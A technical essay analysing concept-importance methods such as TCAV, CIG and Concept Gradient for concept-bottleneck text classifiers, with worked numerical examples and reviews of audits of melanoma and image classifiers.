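Bhan and colleagues need one importance score per concept, so they aggregate its TCAV scores over all classes. If they add them up and the head is affine, the total is the number of classes whose logit the concept raises.

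Suppose a classifier with two-number embeddings has the weights (2, 0) for business, (−1, 1) for sport and (−1, −1) for technology. The builder has three candidate concepts, A, B and C. B's CAV points in the same direction as A's but is a tenth as long.

| Concept | CAV | Business | Sport | Technology | Summed TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.2) | 2.00 | −0.80 | −1.20 | 1 |
| B | (0.1, 0.02) | 0.20 | −0.08 | −0.12 | 1 |
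| C | (−0.3, 0.9) | −0.60 | 1.20 | −0.60 | 1 |

The middle columns give the sensitivities $w_k \cdot v$. Each concept raises one logit and lowers the other two, so all three concepts tie with a score of 1.

Ties are unavoidable with a realistic candidate bank. AG News has four classes, so the sum can take only five values. Bhan and colleagues tested banks of 41 and 100 concepts on it, so at least nine concepts must share a score in the smaller bank and at least 20 in the larger one. CT-CBM multiplies importance by the identifiability score, so the order among tied concepts depends only on how well each one can be identified from the embedding. Averaging over the classes instead of summing would not change the order. Pooling the texts of all classes would break some ties by giving larger classes more weight, but this is unrelated to the concepts' influence.

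Even where scores differ, a concept with a higher sum isn't necessarily more useful. In a four-class problem, reversing a CAV turns a sum of 1 into a sum of 3 if no sensitivity is exactly zero. "No financial terms" can therefore outrank "financial terms", although both give a bottleneck the same information.

The summed score can also change when the classifier's predictions don't. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves all probabilities unchanged. In the example, adding (1.5, 0) changes the sensitivities for A to 3.5, 0.7 and 0.3. The summed scores of A and B rise from 1 to 3, while C stays at 1. Training on the usual classification loss doesn't determine this shared part of the weights unless it also penalises large weights. Subtracting the average weight vector from each class's weights removes it. A concept's sensitivities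 then sum to zero across classes, so unless all are zero, at least one is positive and one negative. With two classes, the summed score is therefore 1 for every concept that has any effect, so TCAV can't rank these concepts.

### When scores between 0 and 1 remain possible

The theorem doesn't apply if a non-linear layer lies between the embedding and the logits. Whether CT-CBM's classifiers have one depends on where the embedding ends and the head begins.

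Bhan and colleagues loaded BERT and DeBERTa from Hugging Face's software library. Its BERT model passes the final vector of a special marker at the start of the text through a "pooler", a linear layer followed by the S-shaped function tanh. Spark NLP, another language-processing library, describes BERT's classification head as a linear layer on top of this pooled output. If the embedding is the pooled vector, the rest of the head is affine and every TCAV score is 0 or 1. If the embedding is the vector before the pooler, the head also contains the tanh and the theorem does not apply.

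DeBERTa's standard classifier also has a pooler. Its default activation is GELU, another non-linear function, according to Hugging Face's *DeBERTa* documentation. The bare DeBERTa model returns its vectors before this step, so cutting the standard classifier there would leave a non-linear head. A custom classifier with one linear layer directly on those vectors would instead have an affine head.

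Bhan and colleagues don't specify where the pooler belongs, but they call the part after the embedding "the classification layer", in the singular, which suggests an affine head for both models. Anyone who reruns the method can check this by computing the gradient of one logit for a few different texts. If the head is affine, the gradients will be identical.

With a pooler in the head, the gradient for BERT becomes

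$$\nabla g_k(h) = \sum_j u_{kj}\,\big(1 - \tanh^2(a_j \cdot h + c_j)\big)\,a_j$$

where $a_j$ and $c_j$ are the weights and constant of the pooler's $j$th output, and $u_{kj}$ is the weight that class $k$ gives to that output. The factor in brackets lies between 0 and 1 and changes from text to text. Sensitivities therefore differ in size, and some may differ in sign.

Scores between 0 and 1 can also arise with an affine head if the analyst takes gradients of probabilities instead of logits. The sensitivity of the probability $p_k$ is

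$$\nabla p_k \cdot v = p_k\Big(w_k \cdot v - \sum_j p_j\, w_j \cdot v\Big)$$

The concept raises $p_k$ if it raises the logit of class $k$ by more than the average over all classes, weighted by their probabilities for that text. For concept A, the sensitivities of the logits are 2 for business, −0.8 for sport and −1.2 for technology. If a text has a probability of 0.6 for sport and 0.4 for technology, the weighted average is −0.96, so A raises the probability of sport. If a text has 0.7 for sport and 0.3 for business, the average is 0.04, so A lowers it. The score for sport can therefore lie anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on which other class the texts resemble. Business still scores 1 because it has the highest sensitivity, and technology still scores 0 because it has the lowest. With only two classes there is no class in between, so using probabilities still gives only scores of 0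 or 1. Hugging Face's standard classifiers return logits, so CT-CBM probably uses those.

### CIG becomes displacement times weight

If the gradient is $w_k$ at every point between the baseline and the input, so is its average, and integrated gradients gives coordinate $i$ the attribution

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = \Delta_i \int_0^1 w_{k,i}\,dt = \Delta_i\,w_{k,i}$$

Each coordinate's attribution is its displacement from the baseline multiplied by its weight. The result is the same for every path, and computing it takes only one gradient, not an average over many points. Because the logits of an affine head never saturate, CIG's advantages over TCAV at this layer come from keeping the size of the weights and taking each text's position into account, not from integration.

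For a text of class $k$, the contribution to CIG is

$$\Big|\sum_i v_i\,w_{k,i}\,\Delta_i\Big| = \Big|\sum_i v_i\,w_{k,i}\,h_i(x) - \sum_i v_i\,w_{k,i}\,h'_i\Big|$$

The second sum depends on the baseline embedding $h'$ but not on the text, so the choice of baseline shifts the contributions of all texts in a class by the same constant before CIG takes the absolute value. With a padding text as the baseline, a builder can compute this constant for each concept and class and see how much of the score comes from it.

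In the example, the baseline is zero and each class has one text. The embeddings are (2, 0.5) for business, (−1, 1.5) for sport and (−1, −2) for technology, and the classifier labels all three texts correctly. Multiplying each embedding by its class's weights, number by number, gives the IG vectors (4, 0), (1, 1.5) and (1, 2). The next table shows what each text contributes to each concept's score.

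| Concept | Business text | Sport text | Technology text | CIG | CIG with unit-length CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.00 | 1.30 | 1.40 | 2.23 | 2.19 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 2.19 |
| C | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.32 |

CIG breaks TCAV's tie and ranks A first, C second and B last. B comes last only because its CAV is short. If the builder rescales every CAV to length one, B ties with A and C comes last.

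Keeping the CAVs' length can make sense if the score is meant to measure how much the logits differ between texts with and without a concept. If the CAVs are mean differences, the business logit is on average 2 higher in texts with concept A than in texts without it, but only 0.2 higher for concept B, so B should score low.

But random labelling errors also shorten a CAV. Suppose a concept occurs in 2% of texts, and the labelling model finds all of them but also marks a random 2% of the texts that lack the concept. About half of the marked texts are then errors, so the mean difference is half as long as it should be. CIG falls by half too, while TCAV stays the same. A low CIG could therefore mean that the classifier hardly responds to the concept or that the labels are poor. Calculating the score with and without rescaling takes almost no compute, and a builder could recheck the labels of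 any concept whose rank changes sharply.

The shared part of the class weights affects CIG too. Adding (1.5, 0) to each class's weights, which leaves every prediction unchanged, raises the CIG of A from 2.23 to 2.43 and that of C from 1.25 to 1.85. In this example the order stays the same, but the gap between A and C shrinks.

### Attribution methods that agree at this layer

A proof about the last layer might seem to justify using CIG there. It appears in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, by Fel, Boutin and colleagues, who study concepts that an algorithm extracts from a network's activations. The algorithm chooses concept vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$ that can approximately rebuild every embedding as a weighted sum:

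$$h(x) \approx u_1 v_1 + \dots + u_m v_m$$

Here $u_i$ is the amount of concept $i$ in the input. An affine head turns this sum into the logit

$$g_k = b_k + \sum_i u_i\,(w_k \cdot v_i)$$

Each concept contributes its own term to the logit, so removing concept $i$ by setting $u_i$ to zero lowers the logit by $u_i (w_k \cdot v_i)$, regardless of which other concepts are present. IG with a zero baseline, gradient times input, and occlusion, which removes one concept at a time and measures the change, all assign exactly this value to the concept. RISE, which averages the outputs under random masks, gives different numbers but ranks the concepts in the same order.

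Fel and colleagues prove that these four methods achieve the best possible results at this layer on three tests. The first removes concepts in order of importance and measures how quickly the logit falls. The second adds them in the same order and measures how quickly it rises. The third removes random sets of concepts and correlates the change in the logit with the total importance of each set. The concepts' effects on the logit are additive, so the best order for removing or adding them is by individual contribution, and the correlation is 1.

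TCAV's directional derivative, $w_k \cdot v_i$, leaves out the amount $u_i$, so it is not one of the four methods. It can be high for a concept that is almost absent from the text if the classifier would respond strongly to that concept.

The proof doesn't cover CIG either, although CIG uses IG. Fel's group apply IG to the amounts $u_i$, whereas CIG applies it to the embedding's coordinates and then projects the result onto a CAV. The results can differ widely. In the example, the embedding of the business text is 2.03 times A plus 0.10 times C. Removing A lowers the business logit by 4.06, close to the 4.00 that CIG assigns to A. Removing C raises the logit by only 0.06, but CIG assigns 1.20 to C. The first coordinate of C's CAV is −0.3, and CIG multiplies it by the full attribution of the embedding's first coordinate, which is 4 and comes almost entirely from A.

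For extracted concepts, a builder could use the contributions $u_i (w_k \cdot v_i)$ directly. Such contributions are harder to compute for CT-CBM's mean differences because the method never fits them jointly to reconstruct the embedding. When there are more concepts than dimensions, or the concepts overlap heavily, many different sets of coefficients can reconstruct the same embedding.

### Would an earlier layer be better?

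An analyst who wants TCAV scores strictly between 0 and 1 could compute them at an earlier layer, after which the rest of the network isn't affine. Aslam and colleagues instead studied whether last-layer scores, which take little compute, can replace those of earlier layers. They define the agreement between two layers as one minus the average absolute difference between their TCAV scores. If all the last-layer scores are 0 or 1, an earlier layer whose scores were all 0.5 would have an agreement of 0.5 with the last layer.

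They tested 28 concepts in 50 concept-class pairs, using three image networks and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. The table shows how well some of their results agree with the last layer when using SignalCAV, which is based on the difference of means.

| Earlier layers, nearest first | RoBERTa, toxic comments | ResNet50, skin lesions | ResNet50, ImageNet | DenseNet121, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.200 |
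| Next | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.662 | 0.999 |
| Next | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.631 | 0.964 |
| Next | 1.000 | 0.903 | 0.352 | 0.529 |
| Farthest | 1.000 | 0.885 | 0.244 | 1.000 |

Aslam's group conclude that agreement mostly stays above 0.75 up to four layers before the last one. For the image networks, 45 of the 60 values are above 0.75 with SignalCAV and 35 of 60 with SVMs. Some of the agreement follows from arithmetic, though. In ResNet50, average pooling is the only step between the nearest layer and the final embedding. Pooling the mean difference gives the same vector as taking the mean difference of the pooled embeddings, so the scores must match when they use the same examples.

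Agreement can be very low. The value of 0.200 for faces means that most of the scores point in the opposite direction one layer earlier, although they agree almost perfectly in the layer before that. On ImageNet, agreement in ResNet50 falls steadily, and SVMs agree better than SignalCAV in four of the five layers. Aslam and colleagues therefore recommend SVMs for such complex tasks.

The RoBERTa results are the most relevant to CT-CBM. SignalCAV's scores didn't vary between runs, so perfect agreement means the scores in all five earlier layers were also 0 or 1, to three decimal places. These layers come before the non-linear part of the head, so if CT-CBM's embeddings come from before the pooler, its TCAV scores could be almost as coarse as the theorem predicts. The evidence covers only a two-class model and three concepts ("insult", "obscene" and "neutral"). The first two are so close to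 the class "toxic" that the model's output should respond to them in the same way for nearly every comment. Concepts less closely tied to a class might give more varied scores.

A better reason to stay at the last layer is that CT-CBM trains its concept detectors on the final embedding and keeps the language model fixed, so the bottleneck will use that representation. A score from an earlier layer measures how the original network responds to a change that later layers may still transform or discard. Fel and colleagues compared four stages of ResNet50 on ten ImageNet classes, and the last stage did best in their tests of both concept extraction and importance.

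*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove the disagreement between layers. It computes a CAV for each concept at each layer and compresses these vectors to a common size. A network then learns to bring vectors of the same concept closer together and to separate them from vectors made with random images. Another network combines each concept's vectors into one global vector, which the method translates back into each layer's space to compute ordinary TCAV scores.

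He and colleagues tested nine concept-class pairs in three image networks, and the standard deviation of the scores across layers fell in all 27 cases. For "dotted" and the class "zebra" in GoogleNet, it dropped from 0.218 to 0.019. However, they train the combining network to minimise this variation, and give that goal three times the weight of staying close to the original CAVs. Lower variation shows that the training worked, but not that the scores are more accurate. In MobileNetV2, "zigzagged" still scores higher for zebras than "striped", at 0.628 against 0.600, and in ResNet50V2 the two concepts score the same.

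The global vectors were harder to manipulate. He's group altered the example images for "dotted" so that their activations in one GoogleNet layer resembled those for "striped". The ordinary TCAV score in that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, and the global version rose from 0.38 to 0.49. This resistance could be useful to someone who doesn't trust the source of the concept examples. Global vectors wouldn't resolve CT-CBM's ties, though, because any single vector still gives a score of 0 or 1 for each class when the head is affine.

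## Whether a high score means that the model uses the concept

A concept can be important to a classifier in three senses. The embedding may contain the concept (presence), a class output may change when the embedding moves along the concept's direction (sensitivity), or adding the concept to an input may change the output (causal effect). TCAV and CIG measure forms of sensitivity, but people usually take a high score to mean that the classifier uses the concept, which is a claim about causal effect.

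### Presence, sensitivity and causal effect

Suppose the first number of an article's embedding tracks its financial terms, the second tracks British spelling, and the business logit has the weights (1.5, 0). A builder scores the concept "British spelling" using examples with British and American spelling. If both sets contain equally many financial terms, the mean difference between their embeddings is (0, 1). This difference separates the two spellings, so the concept is present in the embedding. But the dot product of the difference and the weights is 0, so the business logit isn't sensitive to the concept.

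Now suppose most of the British examples come from a London financial newspaper, and their first number is 0.8 higher on average. The CAV becomes (0.8, 1), the sensitivity 1.2 and the TCAV score 1. But changing "color" to "colour" in an article affects only the second number, so the business logit stays the same. The output is sensitive to the direction labelled "British spelling", although British spelling has no causal effect on the output.

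A concept can also have a causal effect where the sensitivity is zero, as with financial terms in an article whose output is saturated.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the causal effect of a concept $c$ on an output $f$ as

$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid do(c=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid do(c=0)]$$

Here "do" means that someone sets the concept in each input and leaves everything else unchanged. Without the "do", the formula compares inputs that happen to have the concept with inputs that don't. For British spelling in the newspaper example, CaCE is 0, but the formula without the "do" gives 1.2.

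That 1.2 is also the sensitivity, because a linear head's sensitivity along a mean difference is the average logit for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. A builder could get the sensitivity's sign by averaging logits, without any CAV or gradient. So if CT-CBM's head is linear, its TCAV scores show only an association in the training texts, namely whether texts with a concept have a higher average logit for each class than texts without it.

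Measuring a concept's causal effect requires inputs in which someone has changed that concept. *CEBaB* (2022) provides counterfactual versions of texts, so researchers can compare an estimated effect with the change in a classifier's output between two versions of the same text.

### An audit of melanoma classifiers

Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, compared TCAV with experiments that change the concept in the image. They trained a diffusion model to generate images from seven numbers, one for each sign on a checklist doctors use to recognise melanoma. Raising one number while keeping the other six and the starting noise fixed produces a series of similar lesions with, for example, increasing pigmentation. The change in a classifier's melanoma logit along the series estimates the concept's causal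 effect.

To test whether such estimates can be trusted, they trained classifiers whose correct explanation they knew. For each of four signs, they paired images that had a high value of the sign with images that had a low value but were alike in the other six signs. They then trained three convolutional networks and one vision transformer to tell the high-value images from the low-value ones. A sound method should rank that sign as the most important.

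The next table shows how often each method did so. The last two columns give the average rank correlation between two classifiers' concept scores, which is 1 if the orders are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Method | Correct sign ranked first | Same architecture, new training run | Different classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 16 of 16 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| TCAV, the researchers' own code | 11 of 16 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
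| TCAV, Captum's code | 0 of 3 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Regression of the logit on concept scores | 16 of 16 | 0.98 | 0.65 |

A method passed if it detected the sign in about three quarters of its settings, except for the regression, which had only one setting. TCAV detected it in 11 of the 12 convolutional networks and in none of the four transformers. The transformer failures may not extend to BERT, which is also a transformer, because they may result from how Rahman and colleagues computed the CAVs. A standard vision transformer classifies an image from a single special token, but they averaged activations over all tokens, so their CAVs may have described something other than what the head uses. They also used logistic regression for the CAVs, and they note that pattern-based CAVs, such as mean differences, may behave differently.

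The low correlations are harder to dismiss. Two networks with the same architecture and training data should respond to similar signs, and the experiments with generated images suggest that they do. A TCAV ranking that changes this much between training runs therefore mostly reflects something other than the signs the networks respond to.

On these classifiers, regression on the concept scores of real images did as well as the experiments. But this test was easy for a method that relies on association, because pairing the training images had removed most of the correlation between signs that is present in ordinary training data. The two methods disagreed about the actual melanoma classifiers. Regression ranked vascular structures as most important in all six, but raising vascular structures in the generated images increased the melanoma logit by only 0.29 on average, compared with 2.77 for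 pigmentation.

The experiments don't isolate the effect of a single concept either, because the interventions also changed other concepts. Increasing pigmentation in the generator raised the measured blue-whitish veil by 7.2 standard deviations and pigmentation itself by only 3.2. Increasing vascular structures changed other signs in ways that lowered the melanoma logit, which hid part of the response to vascular structures.

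### Controls that mislead

An earlier control in the same study shows how TCAV can pass a test for the wrong reason. Rahman and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the images with the highest and lowest predicted values for blue-whitish veil, without pairing the images. Almost no images had a veil (only 41 of 33,126 reached a predicted value of 0.5), so the two groups differed in the veil by only 0.33 standard deviations. They differed in vascular structures by 1.22 standard deviations.

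In the generated images, the classifier responded strongly to vascular structures and weakly to the veil, as one would expect of a network trained on those groups. TCAV ranked the veil first and passed. Its concept examples came from the same predictions as the classifier's labels, so they contained the same vascular structures, labelled "veil". CT-CBM faces a similar risk because a consistent error in its concept labels would affect both the importance score and the detector.

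The researchers also trained a classifier on shuffled melanoma labels, so it could learn nothing about melanoma. Its largest TCAV effect, measured as the distance from the score of random CAVs, was 83% of the typical largest effect in the classifiers trained on real labels. TCAV ignores how much the output responds to a concept, so a network whose output barely changes can get scores as extreme as those of a working one.

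The generated images did better on this test, with a ratio of 2%, but mainly because the shuffled classifier's logits hardly varied. Dividing by that variation raised the ratio to 47%. With 17 more shuffled classifiers, the rule for recognising a concept's detector would have accepted 4 of the 18 as pigmentation detectors. Rahman and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the size of an effect with its size in several shuffled classifiers. They didn't run TCAV on the 17 additional classifiers.

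### Scores for artefacts a network never saw

We can also know a concept's correct importance in advance if the concept was absent from training. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, pasted the round frame of a microscope lens onto photographs of melanomas. They audited a network trained without such frames, using test sets in which the correlation between frame and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. The network can't have learned to rely on the frame, so the frame's importance should be zero.

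The frame was detectable in the network's early layers, as any visible object would be. A linear probe scores a concept by how well a linear classifier can detect it from the activations. By this measure, the frame's share of the total importance grew to as much as 12%. Scores based on two kinds of CAV also stayed high.

Rane and colleagues repeated the test with a second network that did rely on the frame, and added timestamps to the pictures with frames. No training image had a timestamp. The SignalCAV score still gave the timestamp about 9% of the importance, and the classifier-based CAV score varied between 0.5% and 11% across test sets. An equal division among the 18 concepts and classes would give each 5.6%. A concept absent from the training images could thus score above average because it appeared together with a concept the network used.

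Their method, ICON, analyses all concepts and the class label together. It calculates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the others, and assigns shared variation to the strongest contributor. ICON gave both artefacts less than 1% in these tests. Across ten networks trained with the frame in 0% to 90% of melanoma pictures, the frame's share of the final logit rose from about 0% to 43%.

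One test used simulated images with 100 concepts, 85 of which had no effect on the network's activations. As the correlation between these irrelevant concepts and the relevant ones increased from 0 to 0.6, the probe's scores for the irrelevant concepts rose eightfold or more, while ICON's rose by at most a fifth. At the final logit, though, an ordinary multiple regression was slightly more accurate than ICON.

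Assigning shared variation to the strongest contributor is suitable when only one of two correlated concepts matters. If a network uses both, this rule will probably assign too little of that variation to the weaker one. ICON also only describes existing data, so it can't replace an experiment that changes the concept.

### Networks trained to rely on tags

Most of the tests so far check whether a method can tell a used concept from an unused one. *Visual-TCAV* tests whether scores rise as a network relies more on a concept. De Santis, Campi and colleagues trained five small networks on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. They stamped a coloured tag with the letter C, T or Z, matching the class, on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training pictures. Then they tested each network on 200 pictures per class with the wrong tag, where a network makes more mistakes the more it relies on the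 tag instead of the object.

Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training pictures rose, most quickly for cucumbers, which the networks misclassified as taxis because of the T. TCAV's scores were correct for the network trained without tags. For the other four, TCAV scored both objects and tags highly, and these scores barely changed from one network to the next. *Visual-TCAV*'s own scores changed in line with accuracy.

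The network trained with tags on every picture learned a rule that no one had planned. It labelled any picture without a C or T tag as a zebra, whether or not the picture had a Z tag. The Z tag therefore got a score near zero, although it accompanied every zebra in training.

TCAV may have been at a disadvantage in this comparison, because De Santis and colleagues computed the scores at the last convolutional layer, where each CAV can give only a TCAV score of 0 or 1 if the rest of the network is affine.

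This experiment also comes closest to testing CIG directly. Like CIG, Visual-TCAV weights a layer's integrated gradients by a mean-difference CAV. But it also removes negative attributions and negative CAV entries, rescales the result, and counts only the parts of the picture where the concept appears. Visual-TCAV's success makes CIG's general approach more plausible, but it doesn't show that CIG would have passed the same test.

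### Layers, entangled concepts and position

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, looked for reasons why TCAV scores mislead even when the CAVs detect their concepts well. One is that the same concept can get contradictory scores in different layers. Let $F$ be the part of the network that turns the activations $a$ of one layer into those of a later layer. Steps along $v_1$ in the earlier layer and $v_2$ in the later one have the same effect on every input only if

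$$F(a + v_1) = F(a) + v_2$$

A linear $F$ satisfies this when $v_2$ is the image of $v_1$. A non-linear $F$ satisfies it only if its non-linear part repeats exactly after each step of $v_1$, which is unlikely in a trained network. The two CAVs therefore describe different changes, even if both have the label "striped".

Nicolson and colleagues checked whether the scores in different layers were all above or all below the score for random CAVs. In a standard image network, a quarter or more of the layers were on the opposite side from the rest for 14% of the concept-class pairs, and the layers were evenly split for 2%. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs in several layers. For a bottleneck that uses only the final embedding, agreement across layers is reassuring but not essential.

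Entanglement matters more for choosing concepts. Nicolson and colleagues generated pictures of coloured, textured shapes and trained networks to recognise classes such as striped triangles. In one version of the data, colour and shape were independent, and only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores for the striped-triangle class. In another version, every red shape was a triangle, although triangles could have other colours. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more similar, and "red" also got a high score for striped triangles.

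The paper calls the score for "red" misleading because the network correctly identified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles. That result shows that the network can identify triangles without red, but not that it ignores red. Red is good evidence for a triangle in this data, and there were no red squares to test whether the network relies on colour. Testing it on pictures of red striped squares would settle the matter, and a causal claim needs this kind of changed input. The score can't distinguish a network that uses colour from one that doesn't.

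A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs from examples with stripes on the left had high scores, while those from examples with stripes on the right often scored no differently from random CAVs. Nicolson and colleagues suggest mapping how much each region contributes to the CAV. They also suggest checking that related concepts have the expected similarities, which is easy for text.

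Such checks matter because a plausible ranking is weak evidence that CAVs represent the concepts they are named after. In Nicolson and colleagues' melanoma example, CAVs for medical signs were only 50% to 65% accurate with random comparison images. With images that lacked the sign, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%, but the most similar CAVs were often those with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular vascular structures. Both probably indicated the presence of any vascular structure. The TCAV scores looked convincing with either set of images because they agreed across layers and irregular signs counted towards cancer, as a doctor would expect. Nicolson and colleagues nonetheless rejected both sets of scores.

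### Early warnings about example sets

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues showed in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023) that explanations depend strongly on the collection the concept examples come from. They computed CAVs for 32 concepts in a scene-recognition network, using one photograph collection and then another. The CAVs detected their concepts well in both, but the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08.

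The two collections contained different things. For example, dogs appeared in 12% of the pictures in one and 0.5% in the other. Some of the gap in results may also come from the instability of classifier-based CAVs. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using examples that resemble the network's training data. CT-CBM meets this recommendation by using the training texts.

They also questioned whether networks build their predictions from the concepts that researchers use to explain those predictions. Linear classifiers using an image network's features detected concepts much less well than networks recognised scenes. The median scores were 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes, on a common scale of average precision. If a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than toilets, showers or countertops, it is unlikely to identify bathrooms only by first recognising those objects. This is a reason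 to check whether each concept is detectable before ranking it.

### Concepts that are not a single direction

All these scores assume that a concept has one direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) object in *Concept Activation Regions* that training gives a network no reason to arrange concepts this way. Suppose a network places tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A linear head can separate the four classes. But the average striped animal and the average unstriped animal are both at (0, 0), so the mean difference for "striped" is zero. A linear classifier for "striped" can get at most three of the four animals right.

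"Concept Activation Regions" replaces TCAV's concept direction with a region of the embedding space. Its more flexible classifier compares each embedding with nearby examples, so it can recognise stripes even when the striped examples form separate clusters. The paper's score, TCAR, is the share of a class's inputs whose embeddings fall in the concept's region.

On handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and bird photographs, TCAR's correlations with the true share of inputs containing the concept were 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86, while TCAV's were 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52. TCAR measures the concept's presence. It uses neither the class output nor its gradient, so setting all the head's weights to zero wouldn't change it. TCAV's lower correlations therefore aren't evidence that it measures sensitivity badly.

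Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, keep the link to the output. They train a non-linear concept detector, usually by retraining part of the original network, and write its score as a function $q(h)$ of the embedding. For a single concept, they compute

$$\text{CG}(x) = \frac{\nabla q(h) \cdot \nabla g_k(h)}{\lVert \nabla q(h) \rVert^2}$$

The formula estimates how much the class output $g_k$ changes when the concept score $q$ rises by one. To a first approximation, the shortest step that raises $q$ by one is $\delta = \nabla q / \lVert \nabla q \rVert^2$, because $\nabla q \cdot \delta = 1$. This step changes the output by about $\nabla g_k \cdot \delta$, which is the formula above. Since $\nabla q$ can differ between inputs, each cluster of striped animals can have its own direction.

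For a linear detector, Concept Gradient has the same sign as conceptual sensitivity, so TCAV scores don't change, but its size can differ. Suppose the output is $10h_1 + h_2$ and the concepts are $100h_1$ and $h_2$. With CAVs of length one, the sensitivities are 10 and 1. Concept Gradient gives 0.1 and 1, because raising the first concept by one takes an increase of only 0.01 in $h_1$, which raises the output by 0.1. This reverses the ranking, although Bai and colleagues found that the method of scaling made little difference in a trained network.

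The shortest step may not match how real inputs change when the concept is present. In the earlier news example, the best detector of financial terms was (1, −0.8) and the technology weights were (0.5, 1). The shortest step that raises the detector's score by one is (0.61, −0.49), which lowers the technology logit by 0.18. The average difference between articles with and without financial terms, (1, 0), also raises the detector's score by one, but raises the logit by 0.5. Bai's group prove that the possible steps differ by movements that don't change the detector's score. They choose to leave those movements out, so Concept Gradient has the same weakness as a classifier-based CAV.

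In a test on CUB, Concept Gradient ranked 112 attributes for each bird photograph. Of the attributes assigned to the bird, 98% were among the 30 ranked highest, compared with 73% for TCAV in the same network. The correct answers are again labels of what a bird looks like, so the test doesn't measure what the network uses.

The objection to linearity is weaker for text bottlenecks like CT-CBM, because their concept detectors are linear. A concept that forms several clusters would be useless to such a bottleneck even if the original classifier relied on it heavily. A low score would therefore rightly lead to leaving the concept out, even though it would understate how much the classifier uses it. Splitting the concept into narrower ones, such as "striped orange fur" and "black-and-white stripes", might make it usable.

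### Necessary and sufficient concepts

Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, connect TCAV with a different question, which is how necessary a concept is to a class. They measure necessity by how strongly the concept is present, on average, in the inputs that the model assigns to the class. Sufficiency is the converse, how reliably the model predicts the class when the concept is present.

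Their proof concerns the last layer and the average sensitivity, not the share of positive ones. It also assumes that the embedding $h$, the class weights $w$ and the CAV $v$ all have length one, and that the model predicts the class only if $w \cdot h$ exceeds a high threshold $\theta$. The presence of the concept in an input is $v \cdot h$, and the sensitivity is $v \cdot w$. For every input assigned to the class,

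$$|v \cdot h - v \cdot w| \le \lVert h - w \rVert = \sqrt{2 - 2\,w \cdot h} < \sqrt{2(1-\theta)}$$

With a threshold of 0.995, presence and sensitivity differ by less than 0.1, so either can be used to approximate the other. But at that threshold the model accepts only embeddings within about six degrees of the class weights. Ordinary classifiers accept a much wider range, and for them presence and sensitivity can diverge, as they do for British spelling. The result is best read as a guide to what TCAV resembles in a favourable case.

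Feng and colleagues also show that completeness, the ability of a set of concepts to reproduce the model's predictions, corresponds to sufficiency. The difference matters when choosing a list of concepts.

| Concept | Business articles with it | Other articles with it | Best accuracy from this concept alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "contains figures" | 95% | 90% | 52.5% |
| "central banks" | 10% | 0% | 55% |

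Almost all business articles contain figures, but knowing that an article contains figures barely helps to identify it as business. The concept "central banks" is rare in business articles, but its presence is enough to identify one. A ranking by necessity therefore puts "contains figures" far ahead of "central banks". If the classifier works well, both concepts raise the business logit on average, so TCAV at a linear last layer would probably give each a score of 1.

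Nine concepts like "central banks", each covering a different tenth of the business articles, would together identify 90% of them and reach 95% accuracy. Scores for single concepts can't show this, so a builder has to test the whole list for sufficiency.

People find explanations harder to use as the number of concepts grows, which limits how many a builder can include. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested explanations of different lengths on 125 people. The share of a picture's concepts that participants recognised fell from 72% with 8 concepts to 57% with 32, and most participants preferred no more than 32.

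### Which errors change a ranking

Some errors in the size or meaning of the scores make an explanation wrong but don't affect a ranking, which depends only on the order of the scores. For example, if using a different layer or kind of CAV doubles every score, the ranking stays the same.

Adding the same amount to every importance score also doesn't change a ranking based on importance alone, but it can change the ranking in CT-CBM, which multiplies importance by identifiability. Suppose two concepts have importance scores of 0.2 and 0.3 and identifiability scores of 0.9 and 0.7. The products are 0.18 and 0.21, so the second concept ranks higher. If both importance scores rise by 0.5, the products become 0.63 and 0.56, and the first concept ranks higher.

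Errors that depend on which concepts occur together do more damage. Suppose financial terms raise the business logit by 3, quotations from executives raise it by 1, and company names have no effect. Articles with company names are 60 percentage points more likely than others to contain financial terms, while quotations occur independently of both. The average logit is then 3 higher in articles with financial terms, 1.8 higher in those with company names, and 1 higher in those with quotations. A builder who keeps the top two concepts gets financial terms and company names. Company names add nothing once financial terms are in the list, and quotations, which do affect the logit, are left out.

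If company names replaced financial terms altogether, the bottleneck might still be fairly accurate on similar articles, which would hide the mistake. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, give a more serious example from driving. A model can confuse pedestrians with red lights and still act correctly, since both require it to stop. The confusion becomes dangerous if someone reuses the model's concepts in an emergency vehicle that is allowed to drive through red lights.

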